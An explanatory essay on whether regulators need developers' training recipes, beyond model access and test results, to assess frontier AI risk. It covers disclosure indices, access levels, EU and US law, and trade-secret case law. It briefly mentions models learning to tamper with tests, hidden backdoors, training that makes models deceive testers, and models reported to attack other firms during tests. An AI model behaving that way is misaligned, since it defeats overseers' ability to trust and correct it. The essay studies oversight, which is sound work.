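# Whether regulators need training-recipe and architecture details to assess frontier AI risk

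## What a training recipe contains and how an overseer can examine a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of them are large language models. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because such a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, governments and outside experts try to judge how dangerous each one is, often before the company releases it. They work mostly from tests of the finished model and usually learn only in outline how the company made it.

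The overseers who judge the risk of frontier AI don't see the training recipe, which consists of the architecture, data mixture, training stages, reward design, settings and code. "Overseers" here means regulators, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, auditors and outside evaluators. People disagree about whether overseers need the recipe or can learn enough about a model without it.

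### How developers make a model, and what they publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the fullest count of what companies disclose. It scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the team made the test harder by replacing more than half of the indicators and tightening others, and partly because some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. The index covers only public disclosure, so a company that scores zero may have told a government a great deal in private.

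A developer begins with the architecture, which specifies the neural network's parts, their sizes and how they connect. The network is in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Five of the 13 companies describe their architecture in detail. Going by the scores, these are the same five that let anyone download their weights (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta), as one would expect, because nobody can run a set of weights without knowing the design they belong to. The web summary of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as earning no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture.

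The next stage is pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, often with code and images. The developer chooses which kinds of data to use, in what proportions and order, what to filter out, and how much artificial text to generate. Companies guard this information more closely than anything else in the index. Eight of the 13 disclose nothing about the size, languages or subject matter of their data, and only IBM names the sources it licenses. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet, which would mean that they keep data secret partly for legal protection and not only for commercial reasons.

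Pretraining also takes a lot of compute, or calculation, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Only IBM and Writer publish the figure for their final training run. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Compute is expensive, so developers have a reason to hide methods that save it. The usual measure of such a method is its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same capability. A 3x multiplier would cut a run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP to 2 × 10²³. An unpublished method of this kind is called an algorithmic secret, and it can involve any part of the recipe, including the architecture, the choice of data and the later stages of training.

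A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, and a large part of that work is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule or a second model grades the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grading criteria matter because a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Roughly half the companies in the index name their training stages and say what each is for, a smaller share than in earlier editions, and seven list the capabilities they trained for after pretraining. A company can get credit in the index for these disclosures without publishing any tasks or grading rules. Only IBM releases code that an outsider could use to train the model.

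Safety training overlaps with this stage. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and follow rules about its conduct, and may keep a "helpful-only" version that never had this training. Companies are fairly open about the rules but less so about whether the training works. Eight list the protections they apply after pretraining, three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish measurements of those protections' effect, and no company publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the measurements.

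Testing is the last stage, though it also happens during training. Twelve of the 13 companies publish results on capabilities. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. None of the companies adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. This weakens the published results, because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory, and readers who do not know the training data cannot tell how much of the score to discount.

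IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that some companies can be almost fully open, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and the recipe for a model of that size may contain little that a leading rival would want.

### Three kinds of access

An overseer who cannot read the recipe can still examine the model, but how closely depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing and adds a new one, "outside-the-box".

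With black-box access, an overseer can send the model queries and read its responses, which is enough to set it a simulated cyberattack and see how far it gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say such a test is more informative if the evaluator also has the helpful-only version, the option to switch off safety filters, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that declines to, and none requires access to the model's internals. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, partly because the same test keeps working when the developer changes its training methods. They concede that it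 cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Evaluators can also try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods often miss backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

With white-box access, an overseer can inspect the model's weights, watch its internal activity as it processes a query, and train it further. To look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, the overseer can train the model on a small number of harmful examples and check whether the abilities return. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only provide examples of conversations in which it did not. With white-box access, the auditor can build a classifier to predict, from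 the model's internal activity alone, whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against pandering than the conversations are, though the tools for reading a model's internals remain imperfect. Many arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. In these arrangements, called grey-box, the developer exposes some internal signals and withholds the rest.

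Outside-the-box access means access to information about the model, including its training data, code, documents, settings, and the company's own test results. If an overseer learns that a developer relied on an unrepresentative group of people to produce its training examples, the overseer knows which social biases to test for. An overseer who can search the data may also find problems the developer missed, as researchers did when they found child-abuse material in widely used public datasets.

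White-box access to a finished model does not include its training recipe. The weights result from training, but they contain no list of the documents, rewards or filters that produced them. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, judging a developer's data or methods and working from its source code all require outside-the-box access, and full white-box access allows none of them. An overseer with every training document still cannot run a test without access to the model.

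Unlike the rest of the recipe, the architecture is visible to anyone with full white-box access, who can inspect the layers and their sizes. More limited access can also reveal some of it. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that evaluators can work out a model's size and some of its internal dimensions from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, a common form of grey-box access. A developer that opens its model to inspection should therefore expect to be able to keep its data and training methods secret, but to reveal some or all of the architecture.

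*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the London defence think tank RUSI, uses "white-box access" more broadly, to include training data and development documents. That suits a paper about security, where the concern is everything an outsider might take. The narrower sense works better here because the dispute is about whether access to the model is enough without access to the recipe, and the broader sense combines the two.

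Outside-the-box access also comes in degrees, and most proposals fall well short of handing over everything. For training data, Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

- At the lowest, the developer names the topics and sources it excluded and the dual-use subjects (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) it kept in.
- At the middle level it adds the share of the data that is dual-use and an estimate of how much slipped past its filters.
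- At the highest it discloses the composition of the dataset and the methods for selecting and generating data, and lets the evaluator run controlled searches.

Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), tie how much confidence an audit should give to how much access the auditors have. At the least demanding level, auditors accept the company's own statements about its training processes. At the next, they sample training logs and see some of the training data. At the third, they get all the training data and white-box access to every model. Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable immediately and the third very difficult as of January 2026.

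### Who receives the information, and what could go wrong

The same fact about training has different consequences depending on who learns it. If a company publishes it, every rival and government can learn it at once, and the company cannot take it back. If the company gives it to a regulator in confidence, it reaches a limited number of officials who are bound to secrecy and whose powers to demand information are set by statute. An evaluator under contract sees what the developer has agreed to show, on terms the two negotiate, usually with a non-disclosure agreement. A government institute that tests by agreement bargains in much the same way, and both can be in a weak position. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for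 such models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The case for publishing a recipe therefore has to be judged separately from the case for showing it to a regulator in confidence. Confidential disclosure also has risks. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that a company's own staff may pose a greater risk of such leaks, since developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

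Objections to disclosure rest on two hazards. The proliferation hazard is that disclosed information lets more actors build dangerous models. For example, a group that learned a 3x compute multiplier could build a model with a third of the compute it once required. The race hazard is that a company or state already able to build such models may speed up or cut its testing short if it learns a rival's method, or only that the rival has pulled ahead. A single leak could create both hazards. The size of either effect is disputed, but the current secrecy it would be compared with is already imperfect. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts at least two frontier companies that have lost AI research secrets to theft.

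### The question in dispute

The main question is which risk judgements change when an overseer who already has good access to a model also learns its training recipe. Asking only whether the recipe would be useful is less informative, because more information nearly always helps an investigator a little. Suppose an overseer has tested a model, with its safety training removed, for knowledge of dangerous viruses and has reached a verdict. The developer then reveals that it filtered most virology papers out of the pretraining data. This might not change the verdict, because the tests had already measured what the model knows. It might also shift the verdict by giving the overseer a reason to think that a low score means the model lacks the knowledge and is not concealing it. The answer may well differ for judgements about what a model can do today, whether it would behave differently outside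 a test, and how soon a much stronger one will follow.

One position is that hardly any of these judgements change, because overseers can already get what they need from outputs, compute figures and test results. The opposite position is that overseers must see how the developer made the model, because training can produce dangers that tests of the finished model don't reveal. A third position is that developers should disclose only the training facts that bear on risk.

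## What current laws let regulators see

European Union law gives the regulator a right to an outline of how a developer trained a frontier model, and lets it demand much of the remaining detail in confidence. Each American statute described here requires less disclosure. California makes developers publish a summary of their training data and, under a separate law, a summary of their safety tests. The federal government tests models before release under terms it has not published.

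### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the main trigger for these is training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Act presumes that such a model has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. Whether compute is a good guide to risk is disputed.

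Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model. They must hand it over when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents. Four of its items cover the recipe:

- the architecture and the number of parameters, which in practice means the number of weights
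- the training methods and main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for
- the type and origin of the training data, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, and how much there was
- the compute used and the training time

For models with systemic risk, the developer must also document its evaluation results, adversarial testing and any fine-tuning. Companies that release a model's weights and architecture under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

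These headings follow the recipe closely, but a developer can cover most of them in a few paragraphs. It might report that it used reinforcement learning on programming tasks and rewarded programs that passed their tests, without supplying the tasks or the grading code. An overseer would then know to check whether the model tampers with tests, but the report would not contain nearly enough detail to rebuild the model.

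The Commission also endorses a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter contains a documentation form that breaks the Annex XI headings into specific items, including the parameter count to at least two significant figures and a general description of the main stages of training. The safety chapter adds a Model Report, which a developer normally submits by the time it releases a model with systemic risk. The report must describe in broad terms the architecture, the training method and data, and how these differ from the company's other models. It must also give the evaluation results and the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise, through what the Commission describes as a secure submission platform. Any published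 summary can leave out sensitive commercial information. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

If those documents leave questions open, Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when that information is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to source code. In July 2026 it set out in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* what such access may include: the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require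 the developer to turn off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try. This goes beyond white-box access, but the list does not name training data or reward design, so a request for those would more naturally go through Article 91.

Article 78 limits both powers. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 78 Confidentiality*, authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, keep them secure, and delete data once they no longer need it. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. Whether overseers need the recipe therefore affects what they can legally request. A developer who thinks tests are enough could argue that a demand for its full data mixture goes beyond what is strictly necessary. That argument would be weaker against a request for the outline, since Annex XI already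 requires it.

Ian Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, thinks the article favours companies. He argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that regulators face a high and undefined threshold, while a company can often delay them merely by asserting that something is secret. He wants companies to prove specific harm within 30 days or hand the material over in a secure setting. He also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a credit-scoring firm that would not explain its method. On his reading, the court held that a company cannot decide for itself that trade secrecy excuses it from disclosure, and that a supervisory authority or a court must weigh the claim.

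Gauci also faults the Act for not separating public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators, but he overstates the problem. Article 53 requires companies to give the technical documentation to the AI Office and to publish only a summary of the training content. The July 2026 rules also supply part of the procedure he asks for. In proceedings that could end in a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and can treat the material as non-confidential if the company fails to do so. However, those rules govern whom the Commission may show a document to, and do little to settle disputes over whether it may obtain the document.

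Confidentiality in Brussels is not absolute either. A developer facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's file, which may contain material from other companies. The Commission can show unredacted documents to a limited number of named outside lawyers and technical experts, who are not allowed to pass them to the developer. An expert who takes a job in the same market within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission.

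### What the Commission has asked for so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information late that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests asked about the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, adds that the security questions covered how developers protect models from theft, including by other AI systems, and how they responded to outside evaluators' recommendations. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic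 received requests after both admitted that their models had attacked other firms during tests. A developer that ignores a request or misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

None of these accounts mentions a request for architecture or training methods. The Commission, which has the broadest power of any regulator to see training recipes, seems to have started with security, outside testing and public data summaries. That is weak evidence about what it thinks it needs, because the requests are only a first step and it has not published them in full. Staffing may also have shaped the requests. Agence Europe reported, before the powers took effect, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models and is in close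 contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

### The United States

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. None of these requirements obliges a developer to disclose its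 architecture, data, training methods or exact compute.

AB 2013, also in force in California since January 2026, covers only the data part of the training recipe. It applies to generative AI systems in general, regardless of how dangerous they are. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a developer must post a high-level summary covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of datasets, their approximate size, whether the developer cleaned or modified them and why, and whether it used synthetic data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that the law does not require developers to disclose weights, architecture or the full contents of a dataset. An overseer could learn from such a summary that a developer had filtered its data, but probably not which virology papers it had removed.

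New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like SB 53, the act is about risk management, and it does not require a company to explain how it trained its model.

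The federal arrangement rests on an executive order from June 2026. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a group led by the National Security Agency that was to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, because an executive order cannot create a licensing scheme without authority from Congress, though De Mooy suspects that companies comply because resisting would be worse for them. In the weeks after the executive order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, and the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments, so nobody outside the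 arrangement can tell whether the testers ask about training.

| Regime and recipient | Recipe details | Compute figures | Test results | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation, to the AI Office on request | Architecture, parameters, training methods, data sources and filtering | Training compute and time | Evaluations and adversarial tests, for systemic-risk models | No general right to redact for trade secrecy; Article 78 protects what the regulator receives |
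| EU Code of Practice Model Report, to the AI Office at release | Broad description of architecture, training method and data | In the separate documentation form | Evaluation results and the developer's risk reasoning | Only those that national security law requires |
| EU Articles 91 and 92, to the Commission on demand | Further information it needs, source code and weights | Further information it needs | The Commission can run its own tests | No general right to redact; requests must be strictly necessary |
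| EU training-content summary, to the public | Main data collections | None | None | The summary need not reveal trade secrets in detail |
| California SB 53, mostly to the public | None | None beyond the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
| California AB 2013, to the public | Data summary on twelve topics | None | None | No general trade-secret exception |
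| New York RAISE Act, from 2027, mostly to the public | None | None beyond the threshold | Summaries of risk assessments | Similar to SB 53 |
| Federal pre-release testing, voluntary | Unpublished | Unpublished | The government runs its own tests | Unpublished |

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, starting in 2028. Auditors could in principle examine material that the public never sees, but the value of an audit depends on whether the auditor checks the developer's training claims or only whether the developer followed its own safety plan. An earlier Illinois bill, from 2025, assigned auditors mainly to check compliance with the safety plan.

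### What a company can lawfully black out

Companies could obey the redaction rules in these state laws and still withhold a lot of information, because the definition of a trade secret is so broad. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), which examined draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, explains that almost any information qualifies if the company treats it as secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. This covers architecture, training data, compute and records of failed methods. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain capability could count.

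A trade secret can therefore be the fact a reader most needs to judge the danger. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient safety test that a rival could copy as soon as it learned the basic idea. The developer could lawfully black out the entire procedure, and the public could not judge whether the test works. A developer could likewise black out a training method that made a model more likely to deceive its testers, if the method was also valuable. Companies will make doubtful redactions as well as legitimate ones, since they lose nothing by claiming secrecy when nobody can challenge the claim.

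He proposes two changes. The first is a public-interest exception that would bar a company from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or the company's plan for managing it. The company could still redact on other grounds, such as national security. The second is a procedure for challenging redactions. The company would submit them to the state attorney general with its reasons, and the attorney general could contest them after hearing the company and considering other ways to release the information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several state rules on fracking already let officials contest trade-secrecy claims.

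California enacted SB 53 without either change. A company that redacts must describe what it has left out and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. The statute does not expressly let the attorney general demand that text, so the office would have to use its general investigative powers to challenge a redaction. Hattingh's criticism of the draft therefore still applies to the California law.

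His exception would solve only part of the problem and create another. Forcing a company to publish a genuine trade secret destroys the secret's value, and the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it.

### Monsanto and the xAI lawsuit

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on its effects. Monsanto objected when the law allowed the agency to publish some of that research and use it to judge rivals' applications. The court reasoned in four steps.

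1. It held that trade secrets are property, so the Takings Clause protects them.
2. It asked whether Monsanto had a reasonable, investment-backed expectation that the EPA would keep the research secret, and found that the answer depended on when the company had submitted it. From 1972 to 1978 the statute promised confidentiality, so publishing or reusing research from those years could be a taking. Before 1972 the law had made no such promise, and after 1978 it warned applicants what the agency might do, so Monsanto had no claim for either period.
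3. It held that the disclosure served a public use, which the Constitution requires before the government may take property at all.
4. It turned to payment. Because Monsanto could seek compensation, first through arbitration and then in court, the Supreme Court refused to block the law.

The court let the government go ahead with the disclosure so long as Monsanto had a way to claim payment, so Hattingh's description of it as striking down part of the statute is not quite right. The difference matters for anyone drafting an AI law. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, contrasts this with *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on publishing tobacco ingredients that gave the companies no way to claim compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was a taking. One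 thought that publication completely destroys a trade secret and so is always a taking. The other applied a looser test from an earlier case, *Penn Central*, which weighs the economic loss, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action.

*Philip Morris* also complicates the second step in *Monsanto*. The state had never promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court found that they could expect it because the law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. AI developers have had little time to build such a tradition. Hattingh worries that generous redaction rules will create one and make a stricter law harder to defend later.

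xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the first major test. It sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 and in January asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order blocking the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports its claim that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection. The company argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its cleaning methods were all secrets. In a report carried by SoylentNews, xAI offers the hypothetical case of OpenAI learning that xAI had used an important dataset and then buying the same data. xAI also argued that the law compelled it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and was too vague.

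Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. Mondaq points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes xAI's predictions of disaster harder to believe. The judge also thought the law probably satisfied the First Amendment because it gives consumers facts they could use to choose between models.

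The ruling shows only that xAI had not proved its case at an early stage, and leaves open whether a state could require a more detailed account of training. *Monsanto* also makes timing an important question, because AB 2013 applies to systems that companies released before the legislature passed it, when they had no warning of the duty. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November.

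AI researchers have joined the appeal on California's side. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises their argument that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, partly because undisclosed data can hide an overlap with the test questions. If they are right, regulators need at least the broad facts about training data. The public would not necessarily need them too, because a regulator could check for overlap confidentially.

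### Why confidential disclosure is easier to defend

One judge in *Philip Morris* treated publication as a complete loss of the property, because a company cannot take back what it has published. If the company gives the information to a regulator who must keep it secret, the loss under the *Penn Central* test would be small unless the information leaked, and the company could still expect secrecy. *Monsanto* supports this distinction, because the court treated the EPA's later publication and reuse of the research as a possible taking, but not the duty to submit it. Courts have decided few cases of this kind, so a regulator could not be certain of winning, but a confidential version of Annex XI looks much easier to defend in the United States than a public one.

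Even if a regulator had a duty to keep a company's secrets from the public, it could still harm the company by using them to help a competitor. The EPA could have harmed Monsanto this way by using Monsanto's research to approve a competitor's pesticide. An AI regulator might learn a safety training method from one developer and then tell another to adopt it. Under trade-secret law, the first developer would have reason to complain even if the method never became public.

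Promising secrecy makes developers more willing to hand over their training recipes, but it also creates the expectation of confidentiality that protected the research Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978. A regulator that later found a serious danger in a developer's training method might have to pay compensation before it could publish the details. Musser suggests that lawmakers avoid promising permanent secrecy when they require information in exchange for a benefit such as a licence, and that they provide arbitration for companies that want compensation. Some scholars think the first suggestion would be unconstitutional, because it makes a company give up property rights to get a licence. It is safer to write any public-safety exception into the law before developers submit anything, because the decision in *Monsanto* depended on what the company knew when it handed over its research.

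## The case that outputs, compute figures and test results are enough

A regulator that never receives a training recipe cannot leak it and will never owe a developer compensation for publishing it. That would be a poor reason to leave the recipe alone if regulators needed it to judge risk. The argument that they don't need it goes like this:

1. A model causes harm through what it does. Two models that respond identically to every input are equally dangerous, however differently their developers trained them.
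2. An overseer can test what a model does directly, by setting it the tasks that would matter in an attack or an accident.
3. Nobody can yet read a recipe and reliably predict whether the resulting model will be dangerous.
4. An overseer who has run a good test therefore learns little more from the recipe.
5. The recipe is among the most valuable things a developer owns, so a leak would be costly.

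In this scheme, a regulator uses compute figures only to decide which developers are large enough to need testing. It relies on the tests for the rest of the assessment, so it matters less that compute is an imperfect guide to capability.

The fourth step doesn't strictly follow from the third. A doctor can't diagnose a disease from a patient's family history but may use it to decide which tests to order, and a training recipe might similarly help an overseer decide what to test for. Someone who holds this position can answer that a thorough test would cover the relevant dangers anyway, but that answer depends on how thorough tests can be.

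### What Cen and Alur claim

Cen and Alur give the most careful defence of testing the model itself. They compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's untrained "skeleton" (roughly, its architecture) and the trained model. Only the trained model gives evidence about the system people will use. The same data can produce models that differ widely in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the settings and the learning algorithm. The same procedure can also produce very different models, depending on the data and the random starting weights. An auditor who sees only the data, the procedure or the skeleton learns about a range of possible models but can't tell which one the developer built.

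This argument is weaker if the overseer has the whole recipe, because far fewer possibilities would remain and the overseer could in principle train a copy. But copying a frontier model could cost about as much as training the original, and the overseer would still have to test the copy to find out what it does.

A black-box test works on any architecture, is easy to repeat, and lets an auditor try situations that haven't arisen yet. Cen and Alur contrast this with auditing a company's human recruiters, who would each have to assess a set of made-up applications and could easily disguise their real preferences.

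Cen and Alur call black-box access "minimally necessary" but "not always sufficient". However, they think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary. In an earlier post in *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues recommend adding limited and carefully chosen access to the data, procedure and untrained model.

Cen and Alur also give an example in which knowing a detail of the recipe would have helped. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen that weighting earlier might have pushed the company to justify it.

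Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access it needs beyond the minimum. The auditor starts from a presumption, chooses an acceptable error rate, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. If the law presumes that a model complies, the developer gains by disclosing as little as possible, because the auditor has to prove that it doesn't. If the law presumes that the model doesn't comply, the developer has a reason to hand over whatever would persuade the auditor. A regulator could therefore presume non-compliance instead of demanding training recipes, and let developers offer training details when their test results aren't convincing.

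The evidence needed also depends on the requirement. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law on hiring software, which concerns whether the software selects people of different sexes and races at similar rates. An auditor can estimate those rates from a sample, so black-box access may well be enough. Catastrophic risk is closer to another of their examples, a limit on the worst harm a model does on any input in a large set. The worst answer found in a sample gives a lower bound on that harm, but untested inputs could produce worse answers.

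If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no dangerous answer, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar requests would produce one. That offers little reassurance if the model answers millions of requests a day and some of its users are looking for ways to get dangerous answers.

### Proposals that ask for results and safety plans

Several policy proposals have asked developers to disclose what their models can do and how they manage the risks, and have left out most of the methods. One came in October 2024, weeks after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more contested safety bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, had disagreed about that bill. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) they agreed on four measures:

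- A developer tells the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one.
- It publishes the document that sets out the goals and principles it trains the model to follow.
- It publishes its safety case, meaning its explanation of why the model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe.
- The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

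Kokotajlo and Ball asked companies to share the fact that they had attained a capability, but did not want to force them to reveal "proprietary details about how a capability was attained". They said the public versions of safety cases could be redacted, since the documents might contain sensitive intellectual property.

Hattingh pointed out that even the existence of a capability can be a trade secret. Kokotajlo and Ball partly addressed this by proposing to let the federal AI Safety Institute announce the capability without naming the company. Their second measure goes a little beyond outputs, because a document about what a developer is training a model to do describes part of the training, though not the rewards or data.

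Anthropic made a similar proposal in July 2025, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. A large developer would publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, when it released a model, a system card summarising the model's tests and safeguards. It would certify that it was following the plan, and the law would penalise false statements about compliance. The framework would not require developers to disclose architecture, training data or reward design. They could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and information whose release would endanger public safety or the model's security, as long as they identified and briefly justified each redaction.

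"Confidential business information" is a broad ground for redaction, and the framework has no procedure for challenging a company that abuses it. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in rules that let it keep its methods secret. But these proposals are mainly about what the public should see, so someone could support all of them and still think a regulator should see the training recipe in confidence.

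Anthropic (2026) went further in a second framework, published in June, and called transparency alone "not sufficient". Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted report, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would then publish a review, including whether the redactions were appropriate. The framework no longer lets developers redact public documents on the ground of "confidential business information".

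Under the new framework, a reader of the public report should also be able to reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone who has all the developer's information. This comes close to making the sufficiency argument a legal requirement, and an evaluator could check part of it by comparing the public and unredacted versions. The framework does not list the recipe among the things an evaluator receives, but it forbids evaluators from disclosing a model's architecture, cost or size, which suggests that they may learn some of these details.

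### Could a model help a novice make a biological weapon?

In 2025, Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at a model that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, produce or use such weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes a similar case. A small group with about $15,000, and no member with more than an undergraduate science degree, tries to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. Specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so the worry is that a model will give them PhD-level advice they can follow.

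In their illustration, an evaluator gives the model multiple-choice questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment. Science undergraduates score 60%. The evaluator decides in advance that a lower score from the model will count as strong evidence that it lacks the ability, because answering such questions is easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A higher score calls for more tests. An overseer judging the whole risk would need answers to at least these questions:

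| What the overseer needs to know | How to find out | Does this require the recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Who the attackers are and which steps stop them | Advice from biosecurity experts | No |
| Whether the model gives expert laboratory advice | Test questions, with thresholds fixed beforehand | No |
| How novices and experts score on the same questions | Human volunteers | No |
| Whether novices do better with the model than with a search engine | A controlled trial | No |
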